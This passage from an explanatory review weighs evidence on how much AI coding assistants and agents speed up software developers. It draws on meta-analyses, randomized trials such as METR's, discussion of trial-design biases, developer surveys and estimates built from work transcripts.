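| Laboratory experiments | 0.73 |
| Companies | 0.19 |
| Open-source projects | 0.01 |

The figures for companies and open source were not statistically different from zero. Maier and colleagues conclude that gains measured in experiments shrink considerably in realistic conditions, and that companies should not expect to match laboratory results.

That is probably right, but this comparison exaggerates the difference. All seven laboratory studies measured time, while most of the estimates from companies and open source measured commits. The number of commits a developer makes varies widely from week to week, which makes g small even when the percentage gain is sizeable. At Microsoft, for example, developers averaged about 9 commits a week with a standard deviation of about 15, so the 18% increase that Cui and colleagues estimated there is only about 0.12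 standard deviations. There were also just four estimates from companies, so a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out a useful gain.

Study quality is another reason to distrust the largest estimates. Studies with a lower risk of bias had an average g of 0.08, compared with 0.50 for the rest, though this difference could be due to chance. The two studies that raised the pooled estimate most were both laboratory experiments, one of them with beginners.

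Maier and colleagues also found that the pooled estimate stayed about the same as they added newer studies, and suggested that better models may not be the main source of gains. The data can't really support this, because most of the studies are old, and adding a few newer ones would barely move the running average even if the tools had changed completely. The search ended on 5 December 2025, and many of the studies tested Copilot when it still ran on GPT-3 family models. Only two used Cursor, one of them METR's trial.

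In a larger review, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 different indicators of productivity or related outcomes, of which a typical study used five. They are similarly cautious. They think that AI coding assistants can support productivity, but that the evidence doesn't allow a simple conclusion that holds everywhere.

### Why the trials disagree

The main trials differ in almost every respect at once:

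| Trial | Tool | Task | Participants | Outcome | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Autocomplete, 2022 | One small web server, the same for everyone | 95 freelancers | Time until twelve tests passed | 56% less time |
| Cui and colleagues | Autocomplete, 2022–23 | Ordinary company work | 4,867 developers at three companies | Pull requests per week | 26% more |
| Paradis and colleagues | Three AI features at Google, 2024 | One complex task, the same for everyone | 96 Google engineers | Time on the task | 21% faster |
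| Becker and colleagues | Chat and early synchronous agents, early 2025 | Real issues from the developers' own projects | 16 experienced open-source developers | Time, including changes after review | 19% more time |

With only four trials, nobody can separate these differences statistically. Some explanations are still much more plausible than others.

Familiarity with the code probably matters most. A freelancer who has never written a web server has to look up how requests work, and autocomplete can supply that immediately. A developer who has maintained a project for five years already knows which lines to change, so the AI only saves her typing, and she has to read whatever it produces. METR found signs of this in its trial, where the same developers lost less time on unfamiliar tasks. At Microsoft, Copilot also helped junior developers and recent hires more than their colleagues.

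Developers become familiar with code partly by writing it themselves. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found that students with ChatGPT finished one task in 5.9 minutes, compared with 11.4 for those without AI, and scored higher on the assignment. But right after the session, only 48% of the ChatGPT group could accurately recall a line of the code, compared with 85% of the other group. If this also happens to professionals, they will lose some of the time they saved when they next have to change the same code. A trial that times only the original task would not measure that later slowdown.

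The standard for finished work matters nearly as much. In the 2022 trial, Peng and colleagues stopped the clock when the program passed twelve tests, however untidy the code was. METR's developers had to produce work that satisfied them and usually a reviewer. In a preliminary test on some of the same projects, METR found that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often get the core of an issue right without help. But they typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. Many of those attempts might have counted as successes in the 2022 trial, though somebody still had to finish them to meet the project's standard.

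An agent might produce a working download button for the budgeting app in ten minutes. If the developer then spends an hour fixing the style, adding tests and checking that the monthly email still works, and she could have written the whole thing properly herself in an hour, using the agent has made the job ten minutes longer. A trial that timed only the working button would have shown a saving of most of an hour.

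The company experiments also found a gain on real work, so the difference between set tasks and real ones cannot fully explain the gap in results. Set tasks matter mainly because they tend to be new to everyone and easy to check. The choice of outcome may account for part of the remaining gap, since the company experiments counted pull requests and METR measured time on a fixed list of tasks. Payment could also have contributed, because the freelancers lost money with every extra half hour, while METR's developers earned the same hourly rate however long they took and could experiment without losing pay. METR chose hourly pay because a bonus for speed might have led developers to cut corners.

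The trials also differ in who ran them. According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), METR's was the first independent randomized trial in the literature it covered. Employees of companies that make AI coding tools helped write the papers on the other three. A company that sells a tool has less reason to test it where it is likely to do badly. This doesn't make the three results wrong, and Google's engineers published a fairly modest one.

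#### What newer agents change

The age of the tools can't explain the pattern on its own, because the oldest tool had the largest effect and the newest had a negative one. The trial with the newest tools also had the most expert participants and the strictest standards, so these results don't show that better tools help less. Early agents may have been worse than autocomplete for such developers, who can reject a bad line at a glance but may need several minutes to discover that a change to five files is wrong. No trial in the table compared the two kinds of tool on the same tasks, so this is only a guess.

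Randomized experiments at work have generally compared AI with no AI, rather than a newer model with an older one, according to *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026). Recently published experiments don't necessarily test the newest tools. *ChatGPT: Friend or Foe When Comprehending and Changing Unfamiliar Code* (2026) randomly assigned ten people to work with or without ChatGPT, but the model was GPT-4o, from 2024. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), also a randomized experiment, tested Copilot's code completion, chat and suggested fixes. Neither experiment shows how quickly a developer works with an agent that can finish a day's task by itself.

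Still, the five explanations from METR's trial suggest what should have changed. Unreliable output was the most direct cause of wasted time, and reliability is where agents have improved most. They also cope better with large projects, and a guidance file can give them some of the knowledge that developers had never written down. Expertise will still limit the gain, because somebody who can fix a bug in five minutes has little time to save. But an expert with a reliable agent should at least no longer lose time on average, unless checking the agent's work takes longer than doing the task herself.

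METR's next trial, in late 2025, fits this expectation. METR estimated a speedup for the developers who returned from the first trial, though the estimate was uncertain.

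## Why a trial can miss gains that exist in ordinary work

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to see how the effect of AI tools was changing. By then many more open-source developers were using agents, and a growing share of them did not want to do half their work without AI, even for pay. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded that the trial gave an unreliable signal of how much the tools now help.

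Most of the study's problems would affect any trial that asks people to do some of their work without AI. They don't all bias the result in the same direction.

### The late-2025 trial

The design was close to that of the early-2025 trial. Developers listed their tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The new trial was larger, with 57 developers, 143 repositories and over 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of projects, some smaller, newer or less mature. It also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

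| Group | Task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

An 18% cut in time means working about 1.2 times as fast. The interval for the returning developers extends to 1.6 times as fast. A gain that large is hard to reconcile with the data for the new developers, at least on the tasks they submitted. If AI was making them much faster, the gain must have been on work that the trial didn't capture.

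The new developers gained less, which is a little odd because some of them worked on small, new projects, where the first trial gave reasons to expect larger gains. The two intervals overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance.

Part of the change from 19% more time in the first trial to 18% less among the returning developers probably reflects better tools. But only ten of the original 16 developers came back, and their tasks were different. Results can also vary between trials for reasons unrelated to the tools. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalyzed the first trial on the assumption that effects differ between studies about as much as they do in medicine or economics. On that assumption, the first trial was compatible with anything from 55% less time to 193% more. Most of that range comes from the assumption, since a single study can't show how much studies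 differ. The ten returning developers also make the second trial a closer repeat than most. Even so, the difference between the two results shouldn't be read as a measurement of progress.

METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. It bases this largely on conversations with participants and calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

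### Missing developers and missing tasks

#### Developers who refuse to work without AI

A trial can only measure people who agree to take part. One developer from the first trial, invited back for the second, wanted to help but did not want to give up AI for half the tasks. Others declined. If the people who decline gain the most from AI, the trial will underestimate the average gain.

That is probably what happened, but refusing shows that a developer expects a lot from AI or enjoys using it, not that they work faster with it. Most developers in the first trial kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed them down on average. So the missing developers may gain more than the rest, but far less than they believe.

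The pay cut makes the refusals even harder to interpret. Some developers who would give up AI for $150 an hour won't do it for $50, and METR lowered the pay just as the tools were improving. METR concluded from interviews and surveys that higher expectations of AI were the main cause of the refusals and that lower pay probably contributed. A trial that had kept the old rate would have lost fewer people, though it's unclear how many.

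#### Tasks that developers keep to themselves

Participants chose which tasks to submit, knowing they might have to do any of them without AI. One developer told METR that he avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take him 20. "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed", he wrote.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take an hour without AI. On 60 of them, mostly small fixes in code she knows well, AI saves 5% of the time. On the other 40 it saves 60%. With AI, the whole list takes

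60 × 0.95 + 40 × 0.40 = 57 + 16 = 73 hours,

so the true saving is 27%. If she keeps the 40 back because she can't face doing them by hand, the trial sees only the other 60 and finds a saving of 5%.

Random assignment can't fix this, because 5% is the correct figure for the tasks that entered the trial. Recruiting more developers who behave the same way would make the estimate more precise, but it would not bring it closer to the gain in ordinary work.

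In surveys of developers in METR's trial, 30% to 50% said they were withholding some tasks. The share of tasks withheld could be much smaller. If 40% of developers each held back a fifth of their tasks, only 8% of all tasks would be missing. With the savings from the example, the true saving would then be 9.4%, compared with the 5% that would be measured in the trial.

On the other hand, the withheld tasks may be unusually long, like the 20-hour issues that this developer avoided. Suppose the 8 missing tasks would each take 10 hours without AI and the other 92 would each take one hour. The missing tasks then make up almost half of the work, and the true saving in hours is 31%. To correct the result, METR would therefore need to know how many tasks are missing, how long they take, and how much AI helps with them.

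#### Tasks that developers abandon

A trial can also lose tasks after they are randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

Abandoned tasks also probably make the measured gain smaller than the true one. Suppose a developer expects two tasks to take 2 hours each by hand, and the coin flip rules out AI for both. The first takes 2 hours. The second turns out to need 6, and she gives up on it. The trial then records an average of 2 hours without AI, when the average would have been 4 if she had finished both. METR's adjustment for forecasts doesn't correct this, because she made the same forecast for both tasks. With AI she might have finished the harder task, and its longer time would have raised the average time with AI.

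Developers seem more likely to abandon a task because it's tedious to do by hand than for other reasons, such as losing interest in a feature that would have been quick to build. If they mainly abandon tasks for those other reasons, the bias could be in the opposite direction.

### What the recorded hours leave out

#### Time spent running several agents

Developers found it hard to say how long a task had taken when they worked on something else while the agent was busy. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes describing a bug and 15 minutes reviewing the fix. In between, the agent runs for 30 minutes while she works on an unrelated issue. If she reports 55 minutes, the trial counts her work on the other issue as time spent on the bug, and the gain from AI looks too small. Reporting 25 minutes correctly leaves out that half hour, but she may also forget the few minutes she lost each time she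 switched between the two jobs, which would make the gain look too large.

METR's first trial may also have missed gains from running agents in parallel, because it randomly assigned issues one by one. Someone who is good at running parallel agents may gain mostly by finishing several issues in the same hour. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) provides some support for this from the work of seven METR technical staff. The person with the largest estimated time savings averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52.

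With seven people, this could easily reflect differences in skill or type of work. The extra tasks may also have been less important. But if parallel work does help, a trial that times issues one at a time will underestimate the gain, and the error will grow as more developers learn to work this way.

#### Different quality

Some developers said their finished work differed in quality depending on whether they had used AI, in the code and in how many tests or how much documentation they chose to write.

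Comparing how long tasks take with and without an agent is a fair measure of productivity only if the work is equally good. If an agent leads a developer to add tests she would otherwise have skipped, the trial understates the benefit because it measures only time. If she accepts clumsier code because it already works, the trial overstates the benefit. Both can easily happen on the same project, and the participants' comments don't establish which was more common.

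METR judged the loss of developers and the withholding of tasks to be more serious than the problems with unfinished tasks, time reports, quality and the choice of tasks.

### Speed gain and value gain

Agents also led some developers to attempt different kinds of tasks. A trial can therefore overstate or understate the productivity gain, depending on which gain it is meant to measure.

METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) distinguishes two measures of how much AI speeds up a developer. One is how much faster she would do the tasks she did before AI, and the other is how much longer her current tasks would take without it. The gain in the value of her work also depends on how she has rearranged that work.

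Suppose a developer working on a budgeting app can do two kinds of task. Task A is changing a complicated part of the app, and task B is building an internal tool, such as a dashboard that charts the app's errors.

| | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Done per week before AI | Done per week with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 10 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Task B | 20 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

She works 40 hours in both weeks. With AI, her old week of four As would take 32 hours, so she is 40/32, or 1.25, times as fast on the old mix. Her new week would have taken 4 × 10 + 4 × 20 = 120 hours without AI, so she is 120/40, or 3, times as fast on the new mix. Both figures are correct answers to how much faster AI makes her.

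Her choices also put limits on the value gain. Before AI, she could have given up two As to make one B, and she never did, so a B is worth at most two As to her. With AI, she gives up a fifth A in order to make four Bs, so the four together are worth at least one A. If an A is worth 1 point, the old week was worth 4 points and the new one is worth between 5 and 12. The value gain is therefore somewhere between 1.25 and 3 times. If a B is worth half an A, for example, it is 1.5 times. (This assumes that only four Bs are worth making each week and that every task of the same kind is worth the same.)

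In general, the two speed gains are:

old mix: (Σ t₀x₀) / (Σ t₁x₀)

new mix: (Σ t₀x₁) / (Σ t₁x₁)

Here t₀ and t₁ are the hours a task takes without and with AI, x₀ and x₁ are the number of times the developer does that task before and after AI arrives, and Σ sums over all kinds of task. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, prove that the value gain lies between these two figures if the developer divides her time as well as possible and if doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. The result comes from the economics of prices, where it describes how people change what they buy when some goods become cheaper. AI similarly reduces the hours that some tasks take.

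The more unevenly AI speeds up different tasks, the wider the range between the speed gain on the old mix of tasks and the gain on the new mix. In one of METR's examples, an engineer divides the day between documents and pull requests, and AI helps only with the pull requests. If AI makes pull requests twice as fast, the speed gain is 33% on the old mix and 50% on the new one. If it makes them five times as fast, the gain is 67% on the old mix and 200% on the new one. The value gain in that second case is 124% under the formula METR assumes for value.

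#### Cheap tasks that nobody needed much

METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that someone does only because AI has made it quick. One *Formal Uplift* co-author started building apps for his own use once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each app would once have taken him months and now took minutes. But he had built almost no such apps before, even after earlier models had made it easier, which suggests he had never wanted them very much. Cunningham and Whitfill show that for tasks like this, the time saved can overstate the value by any factor.

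Cadillac tasks, which people wouldn't do without AI, can make up a large share of someone's work. In METR's transcript study, one staff member looked back at eight pull requests and judged that three and a half were work they wouldn't have done without AI. Those accounted for about 47% of the time all eight would have taken by hand.

The research group Epoch AI applies the same reasoning to its estimates of how long engineers would have needed to write the code for OpenAI's Codex without AI. It treats the implied gain as an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something different.

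#### When the ranking fails

The value gain is certain to fall between the two speed gains only if developers know how much AI helps with each task, and those in METR's first trial did not. A developer who overrates AI may move toward tasks where it slows her down, and her speed gain could then be lower on the new mix of tasks than on the old one. A developer may also spend time on a tool now because she expects to get better at using it. METR accepts that either behavior could reverse the order of these gains.

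So the ranking is a guide to which direction to expect, and shouldn't be used to correct a measured number mechanically.

#### What this means for a trial

METR's participants listed tasks knowing that they might have to do them by hand. The developer in the example would probably submit only A tasks. The trial would then measure a 20% cut in time, or a speed gain of 1.25 times, and miss the value of the four B tasks. If she also submitted some B tasks, the trial would measure a 90% cut in time on those, but not whether anyone needed the dashboards.

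METR suspects that the tasks in its trials came from somewhere between the old mix and the new one. If so, the results don't correspond exactly to either speed gain, and they may not match the value gain either. This could explain part of the gap between a trial that finds a speedup of a few percent and a developer who reports working three times as fast. The trial may have left out most of the tasks she has in mind, and she may be counting time saved on tasks she wouldn't have done without the tool.

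### How large could the missing gain be?

The missing gain may not be large. METR thinks the selection effects affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits how much they can distort the average. It is more worried about the most active AI users, who are the most likely to have stayed out of the trial and whose experience may matter most for predicting what other developers will do later.

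If large savings were common among the tasks developers withheld, we might expect some sign of them among the tasks they submitted. The blogger TFD looked for such signs in METR's published data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026). Across all developers, AI cut task time by an estimated 6%. The estimated cut was 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who seemed to gain most had a cut of 25%.

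TFD then made a rough correction by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that their time savings were near the top of what the data showed. The combined estimate was a 20% cut in time. TFD deliberately used assumptions that favored a large gain, and doesn't present the estimate as a best guess.

TFD's reanalysis gives no margins of error and uses a one-hour cutoff chosen partly because it produced a larger difference. More importantly, it covers only tasks that developers were willing to do by hand, so it can't show how much time AI would have saved on a 20-hour task that was withheld. The developer who withheld such tasks expected AI to cut the time they took by 90%, far more than anything TFD found. The gain from AI could therefore exceed the estimated 20%.

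But the overall saving can be much larger than the measured one only if a great deal of work is missing from the trial. A developer's speed doubles when AI saves 50% of her time overall. If AI saves 6% on the tasks in the trial and 90% on the missing ones, the missing tasks would have to make up about 52% of the hours her work takes without AI to reach that 50%. That's quite plausible for someone who has rebuilt her working week around agents. It is much less plausible for the average participant, if METR is right that selection affects only a minority of tasks.

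#### Errors in the opposite direction

Trials can also make AI look better than it is. A trial usually times only the developer, so it leaves out the work her change creates for other people. Suppose an agent saves her an hour on a new feature, but a colleague needs 40 extra minutes to review it and someone else later spends an extra half hour fixing it. The trial records a saving of one hour, even though the team has lost ten minutes overall.

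The risk is greatest when a trial stops timing the work as soon as the code passes its tests. According to METR's *Notes*, a list of its shorter research updates, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the test-passing pull requests that recent agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of coding problems. A developer can often repair such code, but this takes more time.

The evidence on later maintenance is thin but less worrying for AI. *Echoes of AI* (2025) describes a controlled experiment in which developers first wrote code with or without an AI assistant, and other developers later changed that code by hand. The researchers found no clear evidence that code written with AI was easier to change, and any advantage in speed was small and statistically unreliable. They also didn't report that it was much harder to change, which is some evidence against the fear that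 AI only postpones work. They call for further studies of agents, which can write far more code at a time than the assistants they tested.

The developers and tasks missing from METR's late-2025 trial probably matter more than the missing review time, so the true speed gain was probably above the 4% and 18% it measured. It is much less likely that a typical participant was working two or three times as fast on the tasks they did before AI.

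### Designs that could do better

METR is considering higher pay and shorter experiments. These would persuade more people to work without AI, but persuading them would cost more as the tools improve.

Another option is to randomly assign developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for all of their tasks or for none. Developers would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks from the study. But METR expects more people to refuse to take part, because those who dislike doing half of their work without AI would dislike doing all of it that way even more. The comparison would also be less precise than comparing each developer's own tasks with and without AI. Some developers are several times as fast as others, and with a few dozen people in each group, those differences could easily hide a moderate effect of AI.

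METR suggests measuring the gains from running several agents by letting participants work on more than one issue at a time, or by giving them larger issues that they can divide among agents.

Researchers can also choose the tasks themselves, which stops participants from withholding the ones where AI helps most, but those tasks may not resemble anyone's real work. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a set of about 50 tasks for skilled people to do with each new model. It estimates a cost of around $10,000 per model if each task takes an hour. Each task would need a different engineer each time, because anyone who had seen it before would be faster for that reason alone.

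Such a study still needs a baseline for how long tasks take without AI. Researchers could reuse old measurements of people working by hand, such as those behind METR's time horizons. But AI can now do many of those tasks alone, and they no longer represent what engineers spend their time on.

The same article therefore suggests comparing people who use one model with people who use the next. Nobody has to work without AI, so heavy users have little reason to refuse to take part, and researchers can keep adding new tasks. The article also notes a bias toward finding large gains, because AI companies have strong reasons to train their next model on the same valuable, easily graded tasks that make good test material.

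#### METR's fixed-task pilot

METR published a first attempt at this design in November 2026. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active human time for the same task, which was to make a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing AI model) run as fast as possible.

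People working with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people working with Opus 4.6 reached after 8 hours, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

The design avoids several problems in the late-2025 trial. Participants couldn't withhold the task or swap it for another, and no one had to give up AI. Everyone's success was measured by the running time of the script. The study counted active human time, so participants didn't have to decide how to report the minutes when an agent was working alone.

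But the pilot covers only one task, which suits agents unusually well because a script's running time is easy to measure. An agent can try a change, see whether it helped and try again. The pilot gives no good reason to expect the same gain on work where the hard part is deciding what to build or getting a change through review.

The pilot also had no group without AI, so the 1.8-times speedup is Fable 5's advantage over an older model, Opus 4.6. If people with Opus 4.6 were already 1.5 times as fast on this task as people working by hand, the total gain with Fable 5 would be roughly 2.7 times. If Opus 4.6 gave them no advantage, the total gain would be 1.8 times. To find out which is closer, METR would have to recruit people willing to spend eight hours on the task without AI.

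## What developers say they gain, and how far it can be trusted

Surveys can include developers who refuse to work without AI, and can cover tasks they would never do by hand. But respondents have to estimate how a month of work would have gone without a tool they used all month, which is difficult.

### METR's survey of technical workers

METR put this question to 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. They included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had programmed for 12 years but used coding agents for only seven months.

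One question was about speed, and the median answer was that AI made people three times as fast. Three others were about value, which the survey defined as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". In paraphrase, they were:

- How many months would you have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- How many copies of you, without AI, would your team need to replace you?
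- What fraction of the value would you have produced without AI?

The medians for these ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Someone who answers "two months" to the first question should answer "half" to the third, since both mean AI doubled the value of her work. But METR found a meaningful gap between the two sets of answers, so the result depends partly on how the question is worded.

METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, reported 2 times for March 2026 and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. Respondents gave all three answers in one sitting, so the rise is their view in early 2026 of how things had changed. METR points out that 1.3 times fits what developers in its first trial believed about their own speed in early 2025. But those developers were taking longer with AI, so the match suggests that people's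 opinions are consistent without showing that they are accurate.

The sample probably leans toward people who gain a lot. Only about 2% of those METR emailed responded, though the rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts. Half of respondents regularly used Claude Code, and people who used AI more reported larger gains in value. METR paid about 70% of participants, which may have drawn some who had no strong views about AI.

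METR removed ten respondents whose answers had many problems, such as shares of working time that added up to far more than 100%. Most results would be similar with a stricter or looser filter, but the median speed figure of three times could change.

#### Reasons to doubt the size of the gains

METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They knew about the earlier trial and may have corrected for the tendency to overestimate. Alternatively, they may have corrected too much, or done work where AI helps less. METR weakly favors the first explanation.

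METR also looked closely at the seven respondents who claimed a gain of at least 10 times on two or more of the value questions:

- Two had published some of the work, and METR was confident that both had overstated its value.
- Two described agents doing things that METR doubted agents could do.
- One did seem to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was a gain in quantity or speed more than in value.
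- Two gave too little information to judge.

None of the seven claims held up as stated. We can't infer much from this about someone who reported a 1.5-fold gain, because extreme answers are the most likely to contain large errors.

Respondents at least seemed sincere. The median participant said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month, and some gave answers that exceeded their estimated pay. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because a language model estimated the salaries and because employers receive much of the benefit.

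### Did time savings collapse in 2026?

A survey by Atlassian, which sells software for development teams, seems to show the gains shrinking. According to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), the share of developers who said they saved ten or more hours a week with AI fell from 68% in 2025 to 26% in 2026. Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026) gives the 2026 figure as 25%.

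The 68% was already hard to believe. It comes from Atlassian's *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025), which is based on a survey run by a polling firm in March 2025. In that survey, 46% of developers said they saved 11 to 20 hours a week, 19% said 21 to 30, and 3% said more than 30. If we take the middle of each band, the average across all the developers is about 15 hours, more than a third of a 40-hour week.

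The same report cites an estimate that developers spend only 16% of their time writing code, or about six and a half hours a week. So most of the savings would have to come from other work. Atlassian asked about the whole week, and the top use of AI outside coding was finding information. But respondents also named finding information as their biggest waste of time, which is odd if AI was saving them so many hours on it.

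The two years' samples also differ. In 2025 Atlassian surveyed 3,500 people in six countries, half of them managers or above. The 2026 survey covered over 1,100 practitioners and about 400 leaders, according to Inside IT. The mix of managers and developers probably doesn't explain the fall, since the two groups gave nearly the same answer in 2025 (70% of managers said their teams saved more than ten hours). The cutoff doesn't explain it either, because the 2026 cutoff of "ten or more" should be slightly easier to reach. In 2025, somebody who saved exactly ten hours was counted in the lower group.

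A change in the question's wording could matter more. In 2025 Atlassian asked about time saved on manual tasks. A developer who saved 12 hours on those tasks but spent 7 checking the results could correctly answer 12 to that question, and 5 if asked about time saved over her whole week. Inside IT's article doesn't give the wording of the 2026 question or explain how Atlassian found its respondents, so it's unclear whether the two figures are comparable.

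The figures behind the apparent rise from 2024 to 2025 are not directly comparable. In 2024 Atlassian asked developers how much AI tools had improved their productivity, on a scale from "not at all" to "extremely". In that survey, 38% answered "moderately" or higher and another 32% answered "slightly", but Atlassian's 2025 report described the result as only 38% of developers having saved any time.

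Other survey data show smaller but growing savings. In DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026), developers at more than 500 companies reported saving an average of 3.9 hours a week in the first quarter of 2026. Daily users reported saving 4.72 hours, and savings were rising among both light and heavy users. DX asks specifically about coding assistants, which explains some of the difference, but hardly a fourfold one. It seems more likely that Atlassian's 2025 figure was far too high than that AI stopped saving most developers time.

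Atlassian's 2026 results give some indication of where the time goes. Inside IT reports that 87% of practitioners agreed that AI helps them write and deliver code faster, while 65% reported extra work reviewing AI's code. It also reports that 72% found more friction in their work than before AI, but that may be a misreading. InfoQ reports that 28% noticed less friction, and the remaining 72% presumably include people who noticed no change.

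### Estimates from work records

Some researchers avoid relying on developers' memory by asking a language model to estimate, from records of finished work, how long the work would have taken by hand. The two main examples produced some very large estimates.

#### METR's transcripts

METR's transcript study used 5,305 Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. For each person and day, the analyst calculated:

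time savings factor = estimated hours without AI / hours spent with AI

The analyst measured the hours with AI by counting every ten-minute window in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted once, even if several agents were running. To estimate the hours without AI, GPT-5 read a summary of each session and judged how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the same successful output. Its instructions were to give no credit for failed attempts, setting up agents or fixing trivial bugs that the agent had introduced.

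The resulting factors ran from about 1.5 to 13. There are several reasons to think that the true gains were smaller:

- In most of the 34 cases where a person had also estimated the time by hand, the model's estimate was longer. It was usually within a factor of two or three.
- The model tended to assume that a task had succeeded unless the user objected. It also read one session at a time, so it could miss work that somebody undid later.
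- People mostly do work they specialize in, so they would have been faster by hand than the engineer the model imagined.
- The count of hours with AI can miss careful reading. If a developer sends a message at 10:00, reads the agent's code and replies at 10:35, the method counts only 20 of those 35 minutes.

The factor also applies only to work done with Claude Code, so the gain over a whole workday, including meetings, is smaller. It also counts Cadillac tasks in full, and in an internal survey Anthropic's staff said they wouldn't otherwise have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work. For these reasons METR's analyst calls the factor an upper bound, but a "soft" one, because a person who gains even more from AI outside coding could exceed it. The analyst doubted that any of the seven did.

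#### Epoch AI's study of Codex

Epoch AI used a similar method on the public repository for OpenAI's Codex. Three language models read each merged pull request and estimated how many hours one experienced engineer would have needed to write it without AI. Epoch took the middle estimate, spread the hours evenly over the days on which the pull request had commits, and calculated daily totals for each of 41 core contributors. A daily total above 24 hours is more work than one person could do by hand.

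| Quarter | Days of work by a contributor | Estimated at 12 hours or more | Estimated at 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The first and last quarters are incomplete, and the 2% in the first represents only two days. The clearest change is the rise from 1% at the end of 2025 to 8% by mid-2026, which is consistent with agents improving over those months.

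The 24-hour threshold is not very reliable. On the median pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. If the middle estimates are twice as long as they should be, many of these impossible days are ordinary long ones. A contributor who works for three days and commits everything on the third would also have all that work recorded under one day. Such errors presumably affected 2025 as well, so they cast more doubt on the level than on the trend. But a change in how contributors divide their commits could affect the trend too.

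Even accurate estimates would give only an upper bound on the time saved. Suppose an agent writes a 2,000-line testing tool in an afternoon, and without AI the engineer would have made do with a 100-line script. The study would count the hours needed to write all 2,000 lines. These contributors were also building a coding agent at the company that makes it, so they were probably among the people best placed to use one.

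### Three things a self-report has to get right

The argument for believing survey answers is that developers know their own work better than any outside researcher does, so if most of them say that agents make them much more productive, the simplest explanation is that they are right. This holds only if they can judge how the work would have gone without AI, they count the time they spend checking and waiting, and, when the conclusion is about value, their answers are about value too.

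#### Imagining the work without AI

Developers' own estimates of their productivity gains are weak evidence. In METR's first trial, AI slowed developers down, but they still believed afterwards that it had made them faster. In the evidence that *Vibe Coding* reviewed, self-reported gains and vendors' figures were the highest and independent measurements were the lowest, with about 70 percentage points between the extremes. Because the studies covered different people and tools, respondents' errors can explain only part of that gap. METR knows of only one study that compared survey answers with measured times for the same people, which is its own first trial.

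Developers may also find it harder over time to imagine working without AI. DX's *The AI efficiency plateau* tracked developers' answers over a year and found that two-thirds of those who reached the highest level of time savings later reported less. DX suggests that people may start to treat their faster pace as normal and compare new work with that instead of with work done by hand. If so, long-time users would understate their gains. But the pattern could also be partly chance, because when answers vary from quarter to quarter, anyone selected for a very high answer will probably give a lower one next time, even if nothing has changed.

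Developers don't always overestimate their gains. The freelancers in the 2022 Copilot trial underestimated theirs. When METR asked several staff members in the transcript study how much faster Claude Code had made them that day, all their answers were below the factor calculated from their sessions. That factor was probably too high, so their answers may have been about right. We therefore can't correct a survey by subtracting the 40 percentage points by which developers overestimated their gains in 2025.

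People seem better at judging the direction of an effect than its size. *Evolving with AI* (2026) compared a survey with logs from code editors. In the survey, 82.3% of respondents said AI tools had made them more productive. In the logs, the amount typed grew by 587 characters a month among AI users and by 75 among non-users. The two results agree in direction, but the amount typed is a poor measure of productivity.

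#### Counting checking and waiting

Whether people count the time they spend checking or waiting depends a lot on the question. METR's question was about a month of work, which automatically includes that time. If the question is about time saved on tasks, respondents have to subtract the checking and waiting themselves.

Time spent waiting for AI is easy to forget because developers often fill it with something else. A participant in METR's first trial wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he had lost much of the time AI saved him over the years by looking at Facebook or X while a prompt ran, and staying there long after it had finished. He was more careful during the trial. He had also lost time repeatedly cleaning up the same small violations of code style.

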